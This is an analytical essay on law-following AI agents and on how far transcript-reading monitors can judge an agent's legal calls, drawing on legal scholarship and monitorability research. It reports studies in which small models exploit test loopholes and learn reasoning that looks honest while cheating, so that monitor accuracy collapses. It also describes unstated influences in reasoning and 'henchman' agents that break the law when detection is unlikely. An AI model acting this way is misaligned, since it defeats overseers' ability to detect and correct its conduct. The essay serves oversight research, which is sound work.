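# Can monitors that read an AI agent's transcript recover the context behind its legal judgments?

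## AI agents that refuse illegal acts, and the monitors that read their records

Law-following AI is a proposal that AI agents should refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for order them to. An AI agent is a language model that uses software to pursue a task over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages and moving money. The model that chooses and carries out those steps is the acting model, and the person or organisation it works for is its principal. Agents' actions increasingly have effects outside the conversation. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that tools for editing files, running code or executing transactions rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

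*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review, is the fullest statement of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that are loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. They contrast these with the "AI henchman", an agent that serves its principal faithfully and treats legal prohibitions as just another disadvantage to weigh. A henchman would often obey the law, and the article compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. But it would break the law when doing so was worthwhile after allowing for the risk of detection.

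The authors care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk, since an agent that avoided all of it would be useless. They think the case is strongest where agents stand in for government officials, because immunity rules often protect the state from lawsuits after the fact. In one of their examples, an AI prison warden forges a doctor's note, the pharmacist withholds a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged before a lawyer can return the call. They argue that under current American law, that prisoner might have nobody to sue. Their remedy is to make the agent a "legal actor", an entity with legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical study, treats this as the proposal's central innovation. The authors leave open how a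 court would attribute knowledge or intent to such an actor.

### Why the agent has to judge as it goes

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines law-following AI agents as agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The second requirement means that an agent has to make legal judgments while it works. Someone could screen for illegal orders by reading the request before the work starts. Illegal means come up later, perhaps a hundred steps into a lawful task, and depend on what the agent has found by then.

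*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests agents that choose assets for a user's task when the law restricts the use of some of them. It counts a violation whenever an agent selects at least one restricted asset, and it scores task completion separately. An agent can therefore do everything the user asked and still break the law with a single choice. An asset is labelled "restricted" if using it would infringe copyright unless the user has a licence or a legal defence, so the same choice may be lawful for one user and unlawful for another.

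A legal call is a judgment about whether a particular action is lawful. People can make legal calls before or after an action, but an agent must make them beforehand if it is to refuse illegal acts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the agent should sometimes consult a human lawyer. Doing so for every legal question would slow it badly, though, and it would lose customers to faster agents that follow illegal orders. The pressure is greater for autonomous weapons, and the idea of law-following agents comes partly from the older literature on them. Lawfare notes that a weapon with loose targeting standards harms civilians, while one that wrongly refuses a lawful target endangers the soldiers relying on it.

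Writing a rule into an agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent will obey it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models under regulatory constraints and found that compliance under identical conditions varied by 46 percentage points between models. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and news of how peers had fared each produced large failures in compliance. Stating the penalty could make compliance worse, because it prompted the agent to weigh the fine against the gain, as a henchman would. Proponents of law-following AI want the disposition to obey built into the agent, which is much stronger than a line in a prompt, so these findings do not refute their proposal. The findings do explain why anyone deploying today's agents might want somebody else to check the agents' legal judgments.

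### One run of an agent

Suppose a small company asks an agent to make a sales brochure with photographs. The run starts with a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions on the agent's purpose, tools and rules. The user's request comes next. The model then writes out some reasoning about what the brochure needs and where to look for pictures. It issues a tool call, which is structured text that triggers an action in other software, in this case a search of an image library. The software runs the search and returns a tool result, here a list of photographs with their licence terms. The model reads the list, reasons again and takes its next step. In a long job, this loop may repeat hundreds of times.

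Suppose an agent is choosing photographs for a company brochure, and the best one is marked "editorial use only". The agent can use it anyway, choose another, or ask the user whether the company has bought wider rights. The information it needs for this legal judgment is spread across the run. The licence terms are in the latest tool result, the brochure's advertising purpose is in the request, and a remark that the company subscribes to the photo library may be forty steps back.

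The transcript records an agent's prompts, messages, tool calls, tool results and written reasoning in order. The news report *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes how OpenAI collects the conversation history of its internal coding agents, including every user, developer and assistant message, the reasoning, and the tool calls with their outputs. Srikumar and Nguyen, writing about a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, also include exchanges between agents. The transcript does not include the model's internal computation, which is the arithmetic that turns the text it reads into the text it writes.

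An AI model's written reasoning is called its chain of thought. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI models, like people, need to work through complex problems in steps, so overseers who read the steps can intervene when a worrying intention appears. Researchers from several leading laboratories make the same case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warn that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

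The transcript is different from the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one moment. Early in a run the two are nearly the same. When a long run outgrows the window, the agent replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. The agent then works from the summary, while the transcript may still hold the original text. If the summary left out the remark about the subscription, someone who later read the full transcript would know about the remark, but the agent no longer would.

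### Monitors

A monitor is a separate model that reads some or all of an agent's transcript and judges the agent's conduct. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors to track AI systems during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR uses "monitorability" to mean how easy a system is to monitor.

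NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes OpenAI's current four-layer monitoring system. The lowest layer uses probes, small classifiers that examine the model's internal activity and so do not depend on the transcript. Above them, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For the company's most sensitive activity, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its earlier work. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts across context windows to reconstruct what happened, and can run code to check the evidence. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. Checking for illegality is a different task, because an agent can infringe a photographer's copyright while staying within its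 permissions and deceiving nobody.

A trusted monitor is one its operators believe does not share any faults the agent may have, often because it is an older or weaker model. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using trusted AI systems to watch untrusted ones to be among the more promising ideas in AI safety, because they think humans will not be able to judge the actions of very capable systems without help.

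A monitor's timing also determines whether it can prevent an illegal act. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor that reaches its verdict before a tool call runs can block the call, which is close to refusing on the agent's behalf. A monitor that reads the transcript the next morning can reach the same legal judgment, but too late to stop the action.

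### Who should make the legal call

The idea that one system might act while another judges the law predates the Fordham article. *Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022), the first post in an online series, described an agent that need not know all of the law itself. The agent rejects an action that is clearly illegal and goes ahead if there is no real doubt that the action is legal. If the legality is uncertain, it consults a legal expert system that O'Keefe called the Counselor, which might be a human lawyer but in the long run would probably be at least partly automated. The agent gives the Counselor all relevant information, without bias. The Counselor estimates how likely the action is to be unlawful and how bad the legal consequences would be, assuming a fair dispute in which everyone knows the facts. The agent then weighs that opinion against the benefit to its principal to decide whether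 to act.

In this design, the agent decides whether a case is doubtful enough to refer, chooses what to put in the brief, and makes the final decision. O'Keefe warns in a footnote that an agent that wants a favourable opinion may hide what it knows or intends. O'Keefe adds in the same footnote that the Counselor need not be a separate system and that the agent could hold the consultation internally.

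In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues expect that by the time fully capable agents are in wide use, good legal advice will be available at machine speed, either from the agents themselves or from specialist "AI lawyers". They do not settle which of these should provide it, or whether an agent should rely on its own reading of the law or predict what a court would decide. Either way, they write, people will need a way to tell a good-faith effort to follow the law from a rationalisation. This is hard to do if they have only the agent's word.

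The weakest point of the Counselor design is its reliance on a brief that the agent writes. A monitor instead reads the transcript, which logging software compiles whether or not the agent has noticed a legal problem. If the agent never suspects a problem with the photograph, it won't consult anyone about it, but the licence note will still be in the transcript.

O'Keefe also made the opposing argument, in an online exchange under a question posted in February 2020. A machine-learning researcher had suggested leaving the problem to enforcement, by holding owners responsible for what their AI systems do and giving the police AI systems good enough to probe actions and infer motives. O'Keefe replied that such police systems would have to work out an agent's "mental state" as well as its actions, and then match both to the law. If somebody had to build that machinery anyway, O'Keefe argued,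 it was better to put it inside the agent, where it would have a clearer picture of the "mental state" and would not start an arms race between agents that hide things and police that look for them. The researcher granted that a built-in check would be better if every agent had one. But an owner who dislikes an agent that refuses illegal acts can get another, as an employer might replace a chauffeur who refuses to speed.

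That exchange predates agents that routinely write out their reasoning before they act. An outside judge in 2020 would have seen the agent's actions and guessed at its motives. A monitor today can read the agent's instructions, the documents it consulted and its working notes, so the gap O'Keefe pointed to has probably narrowed, though it is much less clear whether it has closed.

The main advantage of an outside monitor is its independence from the agent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes efforts to make the model itself behave well from defences around it, such as monitoring and access control, which can limit harm even if the model is misaligned (pursues ends its makers did not intend). An agent with bad judgment will use that same judgment to decide whether its own acts are legal. A monitor may also have faults, but they may differ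 from the agent's, and the monitor does not have to finish the agent's task.

The agent has an advantage over a monitor because it has already read the request, the licence terms and everything else as they came in, so no context has to be handed to a second reader. Building the check into the agent may also be cheaper. According to Lawfare, AI systems are so opaque and widespread that a regulator could find it costly or even unfeasible to monitor their compliance. A company with its own logs starts from a better position than a regulator, though. A deployer can use both kinds of check, but how far it can rely on the monitor depends on whether the whole transcript is enough to make the legal judgment as well as the agent could, or whether some of the context behind that judgment is missing from the transcript.

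## The argument that a full transcript is enough

A human employee who makes a legal decision may rely on things that no file contains, such as a client's tone of voice or a remark in a corridor. A language model at work on a task has no such memories. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only the text it has read and written, so anyone with the same text and the same ability should be able to judge as well as it can. That is the intuition behind leaving legal calls to a monitor. As an argument, it needs five premises:

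1. The transcript contains everything the agent read and wrote. This fails if the logs leave out something relevant, or if nobody holds the whole record. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the data on a bank's agents sits with several parties that do not share it.
2. The agent's internal state at each step depends only on that text and on the model's weights, the numbers set by training. For this to fail, the model would have to carry something from one step to the next without writing it down.
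3. The monitor can draw from the text whatever the agent drew from it. A weaker monitor may miss an inference, and an equally able one may miss it too if it spends less effort.
4. The monitor can afford to do this. It cannot if reading costs more than the check is worth, or if the verdict would arrive after the action.
5. The agent and the monitor face the same legal question. They do not if the law turns on what the agent knew or intended, because the monitor then has to establish a fact about the agent as well as facts about the world.

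If all five hold, a monitor can make any legal judgment that the agent can. If one fails, it may affect only some judgments. For example, a transcript that has lost the image sizes from a search result is still good enough to settle most copyright questions.

### Rebuilding the agent's internal state

The premise about the internal state is the best supported, because it follows from how the models work. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the standard design) computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, using that token and earlier ones but never later ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) writes this as hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ; θ), where hₜ is the hidden state at position t, x₁ to xₜ are the tokens up to that position, and θ stands for the model's weights.

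Models keep some of these numbers in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) includes a short proof that everything in the cache is a fixed function of the tokens so far, so it contains no information beyond what is in the tokens. The proof assumes that the same input always produces the same numbers. Rounding can differ slightly between machines, so a state rebuilt on another machine may be very close to the original but not identical.

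The model usually samples its next token from several candidates, but the token it picks goes into the text, and the random draw has no other lasting effect. A copy of the agent that reads the brochure transcript up to the choice of photograph will therefore be in the same state the agent was in when it chose. The copy needs exactly the same tokens, including the system prompt and the markers between turns. If the agent had already compacted its earlier work into a summary, the copy needs that summary in place of the original.

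A model's hidden state also almost always determines the text that produced it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never lead a standard transformer to the same final state. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. Collisions are possible if someone engineers them or stores the states at lower precision (quantization). Otherwise, the text and the hidden states contain the same information.

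Information theory extends this to facts about the world. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard statement of the data-processing inequality: no computation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. Let F be an outside fact, such as whether the company has bought advertising rights to a photograph. Let T be the text of the run and S the agent's state. Information about F can reach S only through T, so I(F; S) ≤ I(F; T).

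The inequality must also include the weights, θ, because they hold general knowledge from training, such as the usual terms of photo libraries. It becomes I(F; S) ≤ I(F; T, θ). If a colleague bought the rights yesterday and nobody told the agent, the agent cannot know this, however long it has worked on the brochure. It can only guess from what companies usually do, and a monitor with the same weights can make the same guess. A monitor with different weights may know more or less about photo licensing.

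This argument applies to standard transformers. It would fail for a design that carried state from step to step without writing it in the transcript, which is one reason Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants independently verified reports on the architectures of companies' strongest models.

### Adding "judge this" to the transcript

A monitor is always given a question along with the transcript, and the question's position matters. A question placed after the transcript does not change the states already computed for the transcript. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this by induction. Each position is computed only from itself and earlier positions, so added text cannot change the first layer's values for earlier positions, and each further layer depends only on the one below. A copy of the agent that reads the run and is then asked "was that lawful?" therefore starts its answer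 from the agent's own state.

Monitors usually get their instructions first, so every token of the transcript comes after words such as "you are reviewing the conduct of an AI agent". The model can take those words into account throughout, which changes all of its internal states for the transcript. *DARIC* (2026) measures a related effect in a system that processes chunks of a prompt separately, without the text that came before them. The stored numbers differ from those that full context would have produced, and the difference grows with the number of chunks.

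So a typical monitor does not reproduce the agent's state, because it has different weights and reads the transcript after an added instruction. It still has the whole text, and it may even judge better, because it reads the licence terms to answer a legal question, whereas the agent read them while looking for an attractive picture. But we can't infer much about what this monitor will notice from the proof that the agent's state is recoverable.

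### Having information and being able to use it

Intercepted messages in a good cipher contain the enemy's plans, in the sense that unlimited computing power could extract them. They are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. Xu and colleagues use this example to motivate a measure of information that depends on the reader. They start with a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to carry out. Hᵥ(Y | T) is the smallest average error (measured as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that any method in V can achieve when it predicts Y from T. The usable information in T about Y is the improvement over having no text:

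Iᵥ(T → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | T)

When V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information, but for a real reader it can be much less. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful to use, which is one bit of uncertainty, and a licence written in Portuguese settles the question. The licence gives an unlimited reader one bit of information, but it gives none to a monitor that knows no Portuguese until somebody translates it.

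The translation creates usable information without adding facts. This is possible because the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information easier to use without increasing the amount of it. The same caution applies to examining the agent's internal representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something in a form too tangled for a given reader to extract much of it.

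By step 200 of a run, an agent may have worked out that the company's subscription covers the website but not advertising, and its internal state may hold that conclusion in a form it can readily use. The transcript implies the conclusion too, but the monitor has to work it out again. How much work that takes depends partly on how much the agent wrote down, and agents can now do more without writing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make these systems monitorable are weakening. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

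*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor judged a strong agent better when the monitor could use more computation. The gain was steeper when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning also helped. More computation on the same transcript would not have helped if monitors failed only because facts were missing from it.

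### What written reasoning is worth to a monitor

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a monitor can gain from an agent's reasoning. The monitor is looking for some property Y, which here could be "this action is illegal". A prompt-only monitor sees the prompt, X. A chain-of-thought monitor sees the prompt and the chain of thought, Z, and an output monitor sees the prompt and the output, O. In the brochure job, the prompt-only monitor knows that somebody wants photographs for an advertisement. The chain-of-thought monitor can also read the agent's remark that the best one is for editorial use, and the output monitor can also see which photograph the agent took. A monitor with the full transcript has the prompt, the reasoning and the output.

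The ceiling for chain-of-thought monitors is what the paper calls the Bayes-optimal monitor. It reads the prompt and the reasoning, considers every output the agent might go on to produce, weights each by its true probability, and applies the correct test to each one. No real monitor can do this. The uplift, δ, is the accuracy of that ideal monitor minus the accuracy of an equally ideal one that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

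0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the reasoning gives about Y beyond what the prompt already gave. If the reasoning contributes 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), it cannot raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

High accuracy requires a lot of information. For a yes-or-no question on which the prompt is no help, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits from the reasoning, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919. Going from 90% to 99% takes more than three times as much information as reaching 70%. These are minimum amounts, and a monitor may have that much information and still do badly.

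The reasoning also has to be relevant to the legal question. If an agent writes at length about colour and composition, a monitor can more easily predict which photograph it will choose, but may learn nothing about the licence. In the paper's terms, a positive I(O; Z | X) is necessary for uplift but not sufficient.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting what the agent will do from the agent's reasoning. The elicitation error is the error the monitor would make in applying the test even if it saw the output. If the two errors add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor removes the information gap. For a legal monitor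 that can see the tool call, the main difficulty is knowing the law and applying it properly, since there is little left to predict about what the agent will do.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning but not its action does worst when the reasoning leaves several actions open and the answer depends on which one the agent takes. The paper's example is a correct plan for a recursive program, where a later coding detail decides whether the program crashes. Similarly, if an agent writes "I'll take one of the street scenes" and only some of the scenes are restricted, a copyright monitor can't tell from the reasoning whether the agent will take a restricted one. A monitor meant to block illegal acts should therefore read the proposed tool call as well as the reasoning before it.

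The paper also compares a chain-of-thought monitor with one that reads the model's internal activations. It bounds the difference by the information that the activations hold about Y beyond the prompt and the written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, the text determines the activations, so this difference is zero for an ideal monitor that knows the weights. The probes that AI companies run on internal activity can still be useful in practice, because they may detect information that a limited monitor would struggle to work out from the text.

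### The experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested these ideas by training small models on tasks with a loophole. In the Python task, the model saw two of the three tests its program had to pass, so it could write in the two expected answers instead of solving the problem. The mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the checker accepted anything that compiled, even a theorem that was just "True". A monitor read the problem and the model's reasoning, but not its output, and decided whether the model was cheating.

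The researchers compared three rewards: one for passing the task's check, one that also gave the model credit for looking honest to the monitor, and one that added a bonus for informative reasoning. The model earned the bonus when its output was easier to predict from the reasoning in that attempt than from the reasoning in its other attempts at the same problem. The table gives results at the end of training.

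| Reward | Python: monitor accuracy / cheating rate | Mathematics: monitor accuracy / cheating rate | Lean: monitor accuracy / cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92% / 96% | 32% / 99% | 16% / 85% |
| Task and looking honest | 28% / 72% | 6% / 97% | 0.8% / 98% |
| The same, with the bonus | 89% / 12% | 94% / 1% | 51% / 26% |

On mathematics and Lean, the monitor became unreliable even without any reward for fooling it. The model's reasoning looked honest and had correct intermediate steps, but its output used the loophole. Rewarding the model for looking honest made the monitor much less reliable. A second model family, Gemma, behaved similarly on Lean, where monitor accuracy fell to about 2% under that reward and was 51% with the bonus.

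The reasoning was easy to read even when it left out much of the route to the answer. A separate AI judge scored it from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely it explained that route. Legibility was close to 4 in every condition, but coverage on Lean was under 1 without the bonus and about 2.5 with it.

The bottom row of the table looks better than it is. Once the mathematics model cheats 1% of the time, a monitor that labels every answer honest is right about 99% of the time, compared with 94% for the real monitor. On Lean, labeling every answer honest would score about 74%, compared with the real monitor's 51%. The drop in cheating and the rise in coverage are better evidence that the bonus worked.

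These results also come from a setting very different from that of a legal monitor with a full transcript. The models were small, the researchers had pushed some of them towards the loopholes, and many of the tricks were obvious from the output. The framework assumes that the property in question depends only on the prompt and the output. The researchers are unsure whether it extends to properties of the model's own computation, and a legal test of intent may depend on those properties.

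### Three meanings of "recover"

Recovering the context behind an agent's legal judgment may mean that the monitor has the same facts as the agent, draws the same inference, or reaches the same verdict.

The hidden-state argument supports the claim that the monitor has the facts. If the transcript is complete, the monitor has the licence note, the purpose of the brochure and the remark about the subscription, and the agent had no other information except its training.

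A monitor can put those facts together and work out for itself that the licence rules out advertising. Finding out what the agent concluded, or which facts influenced it, is a different task, and the transcript may not contain that information. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical cases and compared their diagnoses with and without particular details of the patient. If a model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time with a detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers given with it. Among answers the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without written reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

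The prompt included the patient's sex, so a monitor would have had that fact, but the text would not have shown that it made a difference. Rerunning the model without that detail reveals the influence only as a rate over many answers, so it cannot show whether sex affected a particular diagnosis. A monitor checking whether an agent rejected a job applicant because of their sex would face the same difficulty.

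Recovering the agent's context is also different from reaching the same verdict. A monitor can have an exact account of what the agent did and why, and still misread a statute. It can also agree with the agent for a bad reason, or disagree because the law is unclear and it is more cautious than the agent.

A monitor's verdicts have to be very accurate when violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are illegal, and a monitor is right 95% of the time on illegal and lawful actions alike. It catches 95 of the illegal actions but also flags 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are correct. If only ten of the actions were illegal, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

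An agent that judged its own actions as accurately as the monitor would refuse just as many lawful steps. If the agent and the monitor have the same facts, are each right 95% of the time, and make unrelated mistakes, they will disagree on 950 of the 10,000 actions, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the monitor lacked context. Anyone testing whether a monitor can replace the agent's judgment therefore needs an independent answer to the legal question, and should count missed violations and false alarms separately. UK AISI did something similar with a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated the misses from cases that people had identified by hand.

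False alarms take up people's time. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI accepts some false alarms from its probes because the layers above them check the flags. In the example above, a second monitor with the same accuracy would keep about 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 25 of the 495 false ones, so nearly four in five of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same licence clause, the second will confirm the first one's errors.

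When the probes don't flag activity, OpenAI still sends a random 5% of it for further review. In the example, that would be about 470 of the 9,410 unflagged actions, with a less than 25% chance of including any of the five missed violations.

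## What different laws require a monitor to find out

How much a monitor has to learn from a transcript depends on the law it is applying. Under American civil law, a company that publishes a photograph without permission infringes copyright even if it believed it had a licence, so a monitor checking for infringement needs facts about the photograph and the licence. Fraud also requires a dishonest state of mind, so a monitor checking for fraud has to learn something about the agent or the people behind it.

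Lawyers call the prohibited conduct the actus reus and the required state of mind the mental element, or mens rea. The Model Penal Code, a template that has shaped criminal law in many American states, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. *Law-Following AI* points out that every level except negligence depends on what the defendant was aware of or intended, and that even negligence often depends on what they knew. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury, has similar levels.

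The monitor also has to know which jurisdiction's law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates, including where an AI system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, deployer or user is based. The people affected by its actions may live somewhere else. A transcript may mention none of these places.

### Five kinds of legal rule

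| Kind of rule | Example | What the monitor needs to know | Where that usually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mental element | Publishing a photograph without a licence | What the agent published, and whether a licence existed | The tool call; the licence may be in company records |
| Knowledge | Making a statement known to be false | Whether the agent had information that contradicted the statement | Documents and messages in the transcript |
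| Purpose | Deleting files to obstruct an investigation | What the agent was trying to achieve | Instructions, the pattern of actions and written reasoning; possibly nowhere in the text |
| Reasonableness | Failing to take a sensible precaution | What the agent knew, and what a reasonable actor would have done | The transcript for the knowledge; the outside world for the standard |
| Consent or authorisation | Logging in to another company's computer | Who gave permission, what it covered and whether it still applied | A message in the transcript, or a contract or conversation outside it |

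If a rule has no mental element, the monitor doesn't need to determine the agent's state of mind, but the transcript may still not be enough. In the brochure job, the tool call shows which photograph the agent used, while proof of a licence may be in the company's purchasing records. If the agent cannot see those records, a deployer can give the monitor access to them so that it has evidence the agent lacked.

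Rules about knowledge are often easier to apply from a transcript. Suppose the brochure falsely describes a mattress as flame-resistant. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits an offence by making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, if they know it is false or are reckless about whether it is. A monitor can search the transcript for anything that contradicted the claim, such as a failed safety test that the agent read at step 30. If the agent read only that the test results were pending, it may have been reckless, which requires consciously disregarding a risk. If nothing in the transcript cast doubt on the claim, the monitor can usually clear the agent.

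If the law had no mental element, the monitor could not clear the agent so easily, because the mattress might still burn and somebody would have to test it. Removing the mental element therefore simplifies the question about the agent, but makes the verdict depend more on facts the agent may never have seen.

Purpose is harder to establish than knowledge. Suppose an agent gets a warning that a disk is full, receives a letter from investigators, and then deletes a folder of old emails. Deleting them to free space may only be careless, but deleting them to keep them from the investigators is probably a crime. The tool call is the same either way, and the agent knew about both the disk and the letter. Its written reasoning may state a purpose, but that may not be the real one.

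Some purposes are obvious from conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to transfer money to its principal, and they think few people would deny that it intended to get the money. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, someone who acts knowing that a consequence is substantially certain also counts as intending it. So if an agent writes "this will wipe the customer's backups" and goes ahead, a monitor does not need to work out whether it wanted that result.

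The principal's instructions may also reveal a purpose, but a monitor can't always rely on them. Lawfare reports that the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices extend the term "purposefully manipulative techniques" to AI systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A monitor applying those guidelines would have to look for the purpose in the system's own conduct.

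To apply a reasonableness standard, the monitor needs to know what the agent knew and how a reasonable actor would have behaved in its position. The transcript is a good source for the first but a poor one for the second. Research summarised by Lawfare found that when human jurors decide whether omitting a precaution was negligent, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Language models showed the same tendency. That gives some reason to think an AI monitor could predict a jury's view, though models differ from people on other questions. The monitor would still need to know what precautions other businesses take.

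Some proposed standards for AI would require evidence that no single transcript could supply. Under one standard described in Lawfare, an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. To apply it, a monitor would need accident statistics. Under another proposal, the developer's conduct counts as well as the system's, so the monitor would need evidence of how the developer built and tested the agent.

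Rules about consent or authorisation depend on what somebody else did. American law makes it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation, so logging in to a supplier's database with a working password may be lawful or criminal depending on what the supplier allowed. Someone who wrote "use my login" in the transcript may have had no right to share the account, and the supplier may have withdrawn permission by telephone. Medical consent also depends on the patient's state of mind, and a signed form in the transcript does not prove that the patient understood it.

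### Attributing knowledge and intent to an AI agent

AI systems are not legal actors under current law, as Kolt and colleagues note, so the mental state that matters today is normally that of a person or company. The researchers also warn that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to the risk of AI models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. But theft depends on intent, and a monitor that imagines a human in the agent's place still has to work out what that human intended.

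O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on agents, so they have to answer the objection that AI systems cannot have mental states. They argue that many legal mental states are functional. An intention, for example, may consist largely of a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end and to avoid acting in ways that frustrate it. A system could have that disposition without feeling anything. They also argue on practical grounds that the law already attributes mental states to corporations, and they would choose whichever method of attributing them to AI best protects life, liberty and the rule of law.

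The simplest method the paper discusses is to treat a model as knowing any information that somebody gave it during use. A monitor could then establish knowledge by finding that information in the transcript. The paper compares this with a rule that treats corporations as having notice of what is in their own records. It suggests that the same might apply to information from fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or information repeated often in the original training data. A transcript would not show what a model was trained on in either case.

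This method can attribute too much knowledge or too little. An agent that receives a 900-page file would "know" a clause on page 600 even if the clause affected nothing it did. Conversely, an agent might work out from calendar entries, flight bookings and a bank's invoice that two companies are about to merge. It would know each item under the rule, but the rule doesn't settle whether it would know about the merger.

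A monitor can also use the chain of thought as evidence, though it is more useful for establishing a violation than for ruling one out. If an agent writes that an action will have a certain result, O'Keefe and colleagues would treat this as good evidence that it knew, and perhaps as support for a finding that it intended the result. They warn against inferring that an agent is innocent because its chain of thought contains no guilty thoughts. Hernandez Delgado adds that a model may leave out the steps that determine whether its behaviour was lawful.

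Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, might eventually provide more direct evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues hope it could show whether a model foresaw a consequence, which would correspond to knowledge, and whether it treated that consequence as a reason to act, which would correspond to intent. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a "thought logging" system that would record an AI system's beliefs, desires and probability estimates over time. A monitor with only the transcript and not the model's weights could not consult or rebuild such a log.

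The last method uses an objective test instead of the agent's mental state. The agent would commit an offence if it did the prohibited act and a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest marking such offences with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish them from the human versions. Legislators could also write a separate criminal code for agents.

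This test suits a monitor well, because most of the agent's information is in the transcript and its motive does not matter. The agent's abilities are harder to judge. A monitor that knows more chemistry than the agent might see that two products will react dangerously, but it would have to determine whether the agent could have worked that out. A weaker monitor might excuse the agent for missing a danger the agent could easily have spotted. In both cases the monitor would need evidence from outside the run, such as the agent's results on chemistry tests.

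O'Keefe and colleagues expect that courts could often combine these methods, and do not choose between them. A court might consider the agent's instructions, usual behaviour and reasoning, scientific evidence about the model, and what the agent's developer or user had tolerated before. They liken this to the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's approach to corporate intent, in which each side tells a story about the circumstances and the court decides which mental state is most likely. A monitor with one transcript would have only part of that evidence, and two competent monitors could tell different stories about the same run.

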